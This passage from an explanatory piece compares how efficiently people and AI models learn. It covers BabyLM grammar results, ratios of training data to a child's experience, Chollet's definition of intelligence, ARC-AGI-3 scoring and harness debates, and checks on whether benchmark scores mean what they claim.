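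Its best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues compare the best models with people.

| Test taker | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million words | 75% |
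| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| One person | | About 90% |
| 20 people's combined judgement | | 96% |

So on basic grammar, a model trained on about as much language as a child encounters gets most of the way to an adult's score. The human figures are rough, because each person judged only 335 pairs. BLiMP also doesn't test whether a model can tell that a single sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version next to it, as people can.

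The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who moved the first would get "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models hardly beat chance on question formation at any training size tested, up to 50 million words, so slightly more data seems unlikely to fix the problem.

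GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. Children may, for instance, respond to who is speaking, which a transcript doesn't convey well.

In recent rounds, progress has come mainly at the smaller size. In 2025, two new Strict-Small models averaged 42.3 across language tasks and measures of human-likeness, compared with 37.4 for the best baseline. In the Strict track, no new model averaged above 39.0, while the best version of GPT-BERT, a baseline, averaged 43.5.

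The 2026 round uses a different average, so its totals aren't comparable. Yang and colleagues had the highest Strict-Small total on September 8, at 42.25. Their model came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that designed and ran the experiments. The ten entries they list scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a grammar test, and between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge where guessing would give 37.5%. In the Strict track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a record 59.54% on EWoK, another test of basic world knowledge, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained on this much text seem to learn a fair amount of grammar but very little about the world.

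### What the ratio leaves out

People dispute the 150,000 figure mainly because they disagree about what counts as experience. Chen warns that words like "memory" can change meaning when people apply them to machines, and "experience" has the same problem.

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so a child arguably doesn't start from nothing. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not work out grammar from what they hear unless they were born with constraints on the grammars they consider. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither prove nor refute this. Counting evolution as earlier learning lowers the ratio, but it's hard to estimate by how much. If every ancestor's experience counts, the human total could easily exceed the model's.

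A stricter method counts only what evolution could pass on through DNA. The human genome holds roughly 775 megabytes, at two bits for each of its 3.1 billion letters. A child's hundred million words take up about 600 megabytes and a model's 15 trillion tokens about 60 terabytes, 100,000 times as much. Adding the whole genome to the child's total cuts that ratio to about 44,000. The true adjustment could be larger, because a megabyte of genome may contribute far more to learning than a megabyte of conversation. Models also inherit something, since their designers spent decades finding network designs and training methods that work.

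Counting sight and touch can shrink the ratio much further. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued in talks that about two million nerve fibres connect a child's eyes to the brain, each carrying roughly one byte per second. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours would have received about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. By that count, the model has received about half as much data as the child.

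Most of those bytes are redundant, though, because one moment of looking at a wall is much like the next. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in *Language and Experience* (1985) that blind children learn to talk much as sighted children do, so sight can't explain most of how efficiently children learn language. Adding images hasn't helped much in BabyLM either. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines. A model in one workshop paper did, and the paper attributes some of the difficulty to the contest's rules and the image data the contest supplied. Sight probably matters more for knowing how objects behave, which is where text-only models of this size do worst.

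The ratio also doesn't account for how much more a large model learns. Qwen3's training text covered 119 languages and dialects, and more subjects than any person could master. Suppose a model learns what 1,000 different specialists know. The specialists share most of their experience, so dividing 150,000 by 1,000 to get 150 would overcorrect. If 90 million of each person's 100 million words cover shared material and 10 million are specialised, the group's combined experience is about 10 billion words, which makes the ratio about 1,500.

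Results on single skills support this kind of adjustment. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer were comparable on the BLiMP grammar benchmark to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The Llama model had seen trillions of words, so most of the extra text must have gone towards learning something other than this sort of grammar. Counting all of its training text would therefore overstate how much it needed to learn grammar.

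Repeated passes over the same text have the opposite effect, at least for BabyLM. A model that reads a 100-million-word collection ten times has processed a billion words. This raises the ratio to a child's experience from 1 to 10, because the child's figure already includes repeats, such as rereadings of a favourite story. The organisers once set no limit on passes, on the grounds that people can relearn from their memories. Since 2025 they have limited Strict entries to a billion words in total, including repeats, and Strict-Small entries to 100 million. They call hundreds of passes implausible as a model of childhood.

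The limit may have lowered scores. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on May 6, 2026 was 80.75%, for a model trained on about 100 million words. GPT-BERT scored 86% before the limit existed. However, the May leaderboard was from early in the 2026 round, and the organisers had also rewritten the scoring software. For large models, developers' token counts normally include repeated text, so counting only distinct text would reduce the 150,000 figure somewhat.

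### One training run, a million copies

A developer can get a much lower number by dividing the training tokens among the model's running copies. If a million copies of the 15-trillion-token model are running, each accounts for 15 million tokens, or 0.15 times a person's 100 million words.

| Copies | Training tokens per copy | Compared with one person's words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 trillion | 150,000 times |
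| 2,000 (Alder) | 7.5 billion | 75 times |
| 150,000 | 100 million | Equal |
| 1 million | 15 million | 0.15 times |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The top row measures learning by comparing how much text this method needed to produce one trained system with how much one person needs. The bottom row is about supply, and gives the amount of training text the developer has used for each worker it can now deploy. An employer planning to use a million copies has good reason to care about this smaller figure, which falls every time someone starts another copy.

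But the smaller figure can't support a claim that the system learns faster than people, because starting more copies doesn't change how the model learned. The copies also all have the same knowledge, including any mistakes, because it comes from one set of 15 trillion tokens. A million people have heard 100 trillion words between them, many about different places, jobs and families.

Alder's tax form shows when each question matters. If the firm's five tax specialists each need ten worked examples, they use 50 in total. Alder needs 500, but then all 2,000 copies can do the form, which works out to a quarter of an example per copy. That is an excellent result if the tax authority has published thousands of completed forms. If only 20 exist because the form came out last week, the specialists can start work but Alder can't, however many copies are running.

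The same dispute has come up over real costs. The blogger mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card and solved 44% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC-AGI set. An earlier version reported the model's cost per puzzle, and critics objected that this spread the training cost across all the puzzles. mvakde replied that the benchmark's organisers compare every model this way, and that the costs they show for large language models leave out training. But mvakde accepted that the comparison was unfair, switched to the total cost, and dropped the large models from the chart. The total is the better measure for a claim about learning, because nobody could have trained the model for the per-puzzle cost. That cost is less than a fifth of a cent if the 67 cents is divided among the 400 puzzles in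 the public evaluation set.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, made learning efficiency the core of his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC benchmarks, makes the same argument about training data and defines AGI as a system that can match people's learning efficiency.

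In words, a system is more intelligent if it reaches a required level of skill on harder generalisations, with less prior knowledge and less experience. In slightly simplified symbols,

I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill required on a task and *w* is how much the tester values that task. C is a *curriculum*, a course of experience that brings the system to the required level, and *p*(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such curricula. The other three quantities are based on the shortest program that does the task well enough.

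- G, *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of that program that can't be worked out from the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. It is high when the test cases differ a lot from the examples.
- P, *priors*, is the share that the system already contains before it starts.
- E, *experience*, is the relevant information that the training data supplies and the system doesn't yet have, added up over the whole course and divided by the program's length.

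Suppose Alder and a specialist both learn the new tax form to the same standard, each using one curriculum. The values for G, P and E are invented.

| | Specialist | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 10 | 500 |
| Generalisation difficulty (G) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Priors (P) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Experience (E) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| G / (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores five times as high as Alder, although both end up equally good at the form. Alder scores lower because its 500 examples cover nearly every case it will meet, so it has less generalising to do, and because it has to learn more from those examples.

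This approach settles some of the arguments about data, at least in principle. Video of a blank wall adds almost nothing to E, however large the file, because it contains no relevant information. What evolution contributes belongs in P. A second pass over the same text counts only for what the system failed to absorb the first time. Whether a tester treats a model's original training as priors or as experience matters little, since the formula adds the two.

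The main objection to the formula is that nobody can calculate it, because it depends on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does. Priors are especially hard to calculate. No one can list what a newborn knows about objects or faces, and a model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights that even its developers can't interpret. Outsiders usually don't know what was in the training data either.

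Chollet's practical answer is to restrict tests to knowledge that all people share. Psychologists have found that infants have some grasp of objects, goal-directed action, small numbers, and basic geometry. ARC puzzles are meant to require only this knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Knowing English or chemistry doesn't help, so a tester can treat people's relevant prior knowledge as roughly equal and let developers give a machine the same knowledge.

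Two small systems show how much priors and experience still contribute. The model in Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) has 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. mvakde's model fell from 44% to 20% when it had to learn each puzzle separately, so experience with other puzzles added 24 points. It scored 24% when its position code treated the grid as a single line of squares, so much of its skill came from a fact about grids that a person had built into the design.

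Even when a puzzle requires little prior knowledge, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones. mvakde suspects that large language models improved on ARC this way. Their high scores on the first set didn't carry over when the second, ARC-AGI-2, came out, although they have since nearly solved both. The second set is also harder, so the initial drop doesn't prove that the models had learned only one type of puzzle. Still, a high score on a familiar kind of puzzle is weak evidence of efficient learning, so it makes sense to test people and machines on unfamiliar games and count their moves, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

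*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises a broader objection. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. A tester who reports skill and learning efficiency separately doesn't have to settle this question.

### Energy and computing

Learning also takes energy and computing, and Meta published enough about the largest Llama 3.1 model to compare both. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Meta reports that training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and 30.8 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 22 million kilowatt-hours.

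The brain's computing power is much less certain. Joseph Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates that, more likely than not, 10^15 operations per second are enough to do what the brain does. The method he trusts most gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17.

| Resource | Person to age 18 | Llama 3.1 training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 million words | 15 trillion tokens | 150,000 |
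| Energy | 3,200 kilowatt-hours | 22 million kilowatt-hours | About 7,000 |
| Operations | 6 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 70 |

Across Carlsmith's range, the last ratio ranges from about 7,000 to 0.7, so the model may have used slightly less computing than a growing brain. The energy figure is more certain, but it depends on what the tester includes. Here it leaves out cooling and failed experiments for the model, and the rest of the body, the school and the teachers for the person.

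BabyLM models have the opposite balance. The organisers chose not to limit computing, partly because entries probably don't use more than a child's brain does. The 2025 version of GPT-BERT for the Strict track had about 120 million weights and processed 1.6 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes around 10^18 operations. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second would perform that many in about 20 minutes.

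More computing may not be enough for these models to catch up with children. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computing tended to score higher. But after the organisers limited the number of words a model could process, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computing and scores in either the Strict or the Strict-Small track. The best results came from changes to the models' design and to what they were trained to predict.

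## A worked comparison with people: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 compares how efficiently people and machines learn. Both play the same unfamiliar video games without instructions, and ARC Prize counts the moves each needs to win.

Its forerunners, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are sets of coloured-grid puzzles. People take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first set and five minutes for one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models' scores on the first set rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to figures from Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. High scores came sooner on the second set, where the winning score in ARC Prize's yearly contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal reports in *ARC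 Prize 2026* (2026).

ARC Prize, like mvakde, thinks some of this progress came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps ones the models generated themselves. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or specify which colour each number stood for. ARC Prize therefore keeps most of ARC-AGI-3's material private and tried to make the private games unlike the public ones.

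### The games and the players

The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses another 55, the *semi-private* set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 for its contest. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click, and the grid changes only when the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

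ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. They got through about nine games on average. Chollet, posting as fchollet, wrote that many of them were unemployed or under-employed, whereas many AI benchmarks use PhD holders as a baseline.

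A game qualified only if at least two people completed all its levels, usually out of about ten who tried. This rule guarantees that ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is true, even if most people fail. If one person in five can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers do so is 62%.

In the published results for the public games, all ten people who played the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 plays of bp35 succeeded. Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Many of the unfinished plays came close. In bp35, for instance, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels.

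The pay also affects the comparison. Participants earned more for solving more games before the session ended, but nothing extra for using fewer moves. Someone who tried things quickly had a better chance of earning another $5 than someone who thought carefully before each move. The human move counts are therefore probably higher than they would have been if ARC Prize had paid for efficiency.

### From moves to a score

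For each level the machine completes, the score is

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here *h* is the human baseline in moves and *a* is the number of moves the machine took. ARC Prize's current documentation caps the score for a level at 1.15. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* instead caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of 1.32. The paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum, so the equation seems to be a mistake.

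The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. A level the machine doesn't complete scores zero. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores. Here is an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Human moves | Machine moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
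| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | 140 | 200 | | 15 | 9.75 |

The machine scores 9.75 out of 15, or 65%. Without the squaring, it would score 77%. If it had played the earlier levels the same way but failed the last one, it would have scored 32%.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to discourage systems from trying everything until something works. momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that this makes the score close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches people. A machine that finished every level of every game in three times as many moves as people would score 11%, which sounds like failure but would be impressive. However, the squaring can't explain the scores below 1% at the benchmark's launch. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level,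 so any level it completes earns at least 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight.

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels the machine completed, so the score can never exceed 100%. A machine that matches the baseline on every level gets 100%, and so does one that needs a tenth as many moves. In the example, cutting level 5 from 50 moves to 5 would raise the score only from 65% to 70%. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result, but it also means the score can't show how far ahead of people a system is.

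A machine can also score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level. If it earned the maximum 1.15 on each of the first four levels, it could take 59 moves on the fifth, where the baseline is 50, and still score 100%. ARC Prize's description of 100% as matching or beating the median on every level is therefore slightly too strong.

#### Which person sets the baseline

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among the roughly ten people who tried the game. One early choice could put the lowest move count out of reach, so a very tight baseline rewarded luck. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that ARC Prize switched to the median player on April 14, 2026, and raised the cap on each level from 1 to 1.15. When the number of players is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two.

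ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point, but the score on a single level can change far more. Suppose ten people completed a level in 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 26, 30, 34, 40 and 60 moves. The old baseline would be 15 and the new one 26, so the score of a machine that took 30 moves would rise from 25% to 75%.

The median covers only people who completed the level, so the standard gets tougher as players drop out. If all 14 people clear the first level of bp35, the baseline is the eighth-best result. Only two cleared the last level, so the baseline there is the slower of their two results, which is also the second-best among the 14 who started. The rule change therefore did not affect that level's baseline, and that level counts nine times as much as the first.

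A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average participant would get. OpenAI estimates the average at 48% from the public games' records, and momom2 estimates it at 40% to 80% from the paper's graphs.

#### What the move count leaves out

Only moves that affect the game count toward the score. Between moves, a model can reason for an hour, write millions of tokens, or run a program that simulates the game and try a thousand plans in it, without lowering its score. People can also plan in their heads, but much less thoroughly, and they had to finish within 30 minutes. Their median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

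*Action efficiency*, the number of moves a person needs in a new environment divided by the number the machine needs, measures how much a learner gets out of each interaction, not latency or computing. It suits tasks where trying something is expensive or dangerous, as in a chemistry laboratory. Otherwise, a user might prefer a system that makes twice as many moves but finishes in a tenth of the time.

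### From under 1% to 100%

Progress on the semi-private games was very fast. The first column shows scores with the *standard harness*, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. The second shows scores with a *provider adapter*, which uses the company's own features for managing the model's memory.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
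| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the four models ARC Prize reported at launch. Its successor, Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Five months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening.

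ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences between top scores mean very little. With the adapter, Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at its four highest reasoning-effort settings, and the best score didn't come from the highest setting.

### The dispute over harnesses

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software built around the model. ARC Prize originally wanted to keep it as simple as possible, so that scores would reflect the model's intelligence and not the ingenuity of whoever built the software. The official leaderboard therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools.

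ARC Prize had some evidence for this position. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search the history of its own moves. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but its score on bp35 stayed at 0%. Few people could finish bp35 either. The researchers had worked from a few public games, and ARC Prize concluded that a harness designed around known games doesn't carry over reliably to new ones.

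OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made the opposing case in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

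OpenAI switched on two features from its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced roughly a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is convincing because Sol had trained with its earlier reasoning in view.

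Chollet largely accepted the argument. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that people had built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings and asked for clear reporting of settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

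The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the participants could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier and didn't have to rely on notes. The standard harness lets a model carry notes forward, so its score partly measures how well the model writes notes to itself. That is useful to know, and a common interface is better for comparing one company's model with another's. On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points, and Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, against 97.5% with an adapter.

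Memory also seems to matter more on these games than the amount of reasoning before each move. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. Constantin also corrects a comparison that spread widely after Astra's launch, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

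#### 100% on the public games

Before Astra, some teams reached 100% or close to it by building much more elaborate software. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% inside AVO, up from a 30% baseline. AVO is an agent system that NVIDIA first used to speed up programs for its chips. It gives the model tools and a lasting memory, and a supervisor steps in when progress stalls. The system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games.

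NVIDIA's result is good evidence that a system can do far more than the model inside it. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would do on unfamiliar games, because anyone can study the public ones in advance. ARC Prize excludes public scores from its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The 30% also appears to be Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games. If so, the 70-point rise compares scores from two different sets of games.

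*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Schema that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, Schema replayed it with another model and kept the higher score, whereas the participants in San Francisco had no second attempt.

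It isn't clear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as "significantly more difficult", but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. Sol did better on the public games, which fits the paper's description, but results from one model with a poor memory aren't enough to decide.

### What a game costs

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 at retail prices, and its best run with the standard harness cost $26,098. Both exceeded the $10,000 limit per run that the testing policy still gives. The runs cost about $340 and $475 per game, respectively, across the 55 semi-private games. A human participant who received $130 and attempted nine games cost about $14 per game, plus any bonuses.

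Cost per solved game is a better comparison, though, because Astra completed nearly everything and people didn't. If participants solved 42% of the games they tried, as on the public set, each solved game cost ARC Prize about $39, including the $5 bonus. Astra with the adapter cost roughly nine times as much. These figures exclude the testing centre and its staff for the human participants, and the cost of training for Astra.

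More reasoning made Astra cheaper to run with the standard harness. At medium effort it scored 38.6% and cost $48,090, while at maximum effort it scored 62.7% for little more than half the price. It needed fewer moves at maximum effort, and ARC Prize paid for the model to process the game at each one.

Much cheaper systems score almost as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on a model that anyone can download. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run cost $18, slightly more than a participant's basic pay for one game. The entry keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and its weights were not trained on the test games. But Frieder prepared it specifically for this kind of test, so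 the $18 doesn't include much of the work that made such a cheap run possible. ARC Prize's official leaderboard tries to exclude systems prepared in this way.

### What Astra's score shows about learning

With its memory intact, Astra worked out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person who succeeded at them. This is real evidence that it learns efficiently within a task, and no model had come close six months earlier. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the people in the human baseline were hurried, but stronger because the baseline excludes everyone who failed a level.

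The move count leaves out prior knowledge, which is part of Chollet's definition. People have handled objects all their lives and may have played video games for years. Outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra's training included. OpenAI could have generated thousands between March and September, as ARC Prize believes developers did with the earlier puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the benchmark. Testing the same version of Astra on new games of a deliberately different type would help show how much of its skill is general.

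The test also doesn't measure whether Astra still knows the rules of a game a week later, or whether playing one game makes it better at the next.

ARC Prize says the result isn't proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games also exclude specialist knowledge by design, so a perfect score would be little evidence of how quickly Alder could master a new tax form.

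A machine can also beat the median successful player without beating the best one. ARC Prize has the lowest first-attempt move count for each level, so it could report how often Astra uses fewer moves. It has released all 342 human replays for the public games, so anyone could calculate where a machine ranks among the people who tried them.

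## Checking that the result means what it says

A tester who has scores for the system and for people, and a figure for speed or scale, still has to check whether these results support the claim. The first step is to check the test itself, because even a precise score can't support the claim if it comes from the wrong test.

| Check | Question | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the test measure the ability it is named after? | Scores change with the answer format or don't predict real work |
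| Measurement invariance | Does a score mean the same thing in people and machines? | Questions that are easy for people are hard for the machine, or the reverse |
| Contamination | Had the model seen the questions? | The score drops on new or reworded questions |
| Consistency | Is the system right every time? | It can solve nearly everything once but often fails on a repeat |
| Saturation | Does the test have room at the top? | All the leading systems get nearly full marks |
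| Sampling error | Could luck explain the lead? | The range of uncertainty around the machine's score includes the human score |

### Does the test measure the named ability?

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original studies of those tests. Most questions in such tests involve choosing the feeling or response that best fits a described situation, so the result shows that the models are better at picking the expected answer. It doesn't establish superhuman emotional intelligence, which also includes skills such as noticing that a client is upset and hiding it.

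*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. One check is whether scores predict behaviour outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to 17 models, using tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The models' scores didn't match their behaviour in practical tasks, and in some cases the two were negatively correlated.

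Many benchmarks come with no evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately well, so these percentages are approximate.

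Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger ones. Someone testing Alder on tax law should look for similar gaps between the exam and real work. For example, the exam may always supply the relevant facts, while real clients often leave some out.

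Changing the answer format is an easy check. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models the same written pattern puzzles with and without multiple-choice options. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56% with options to 38.5% without them, while GPT-5's rose from 54% to 60.5%. The two models looked about equally good at abstract reasoning when they had options, but GPT-5 scored 22 points higher when they didn't.

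### Does a score mean the same thing in people and machines?

A test can measure an ability well in people and badly in machines. *Measurement invariance* means that it works the same way in both groups. Formally,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the true level of the ability, *g* is the group (people or machines), and F is the probability distribution of the answers. If a person and a machine are equally good at tax law, they should have the same chance of getting each question right. If they don't, a person and a machine with the same score may differ in ability.

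A single faulty question can make a result misleading. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares models with 267 first-year physics students on 21 questions about relative motion. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 answered one question wrong in 97% of its attempts, while 87% of the students got it right. The cause was a fault in the English translation. A tester who looked only at total scores would have counted these wrong answers as a failure in physics.

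The problem is worse in personality tests. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), an anxious person might give 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". Someone who tends to agree with everything might give 4 to both. Half the difference between the two answers measures anxiety relative to the midpoint of the scale, giving 1 for the first person and 0 for the second. The average of the answers, minus the midpoint of 3, measures the tendency to agree, giving 0 for the first person and 1 for the second.

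*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) used this method on 56 models and 20,993 people who answered the same 300 questions. A tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, whatever the question, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models but only 9–16% of the variation between people. The best models had less of this bias, but still more than people. A law exam has right answers, so agreeing with everything wouldn't help, but a preference for option A could still distort a multiple-choice score.

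An ability test may also measure different things in people and in models. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a memory game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens. People did better when they had a record of their earlier moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the full record, yet GPT-5 scored only 63% in one picture version and 99% when the same information was also available as text. A low score could therefore mean poor memory in a person and poor reading of images in a model. The human sample had only 11 people, but that doesn't affect the difference between GPT-5's two scores.

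#### Does AI need its own tests?

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a model a human psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists choose and weight the questions in a human test by studying how people answer them, and those choices may not suit a machine. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to find out how models differ from one another and design tests around those differences. They admit that nobody yet knows what a representative sample of models would be.

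In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) see value in a comparative approach. AI researchers could borrow methods from people who study animal minds, who have spent decades adapting tests to subjects that aren't human. For instance, if a crow fails a task designed for hands, a careful researcher redesigns the task before drawing conclusions about the crow's intelligence.

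Much of this disagreement is about explanations. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a machine works as people do from the fact that it produces the same output. A claim about performance doesn't need that inference, just as a plane can be faster than a bird without flapping its wings.

So human tests allow a limited comparison. They can show that Alder answered more of these tax questions correctly than the specialists did, however it reached its answers. Claiming that Alder is better at tax than the specialists is riskier, because that assumes the exam predicts performance on the rest of the job equally well for both. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully, but point out that these rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A machine's lead over people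 on one task may therefore disappear on another, which is one more reason to test both on the actual job.

### Had the model seen the questions?

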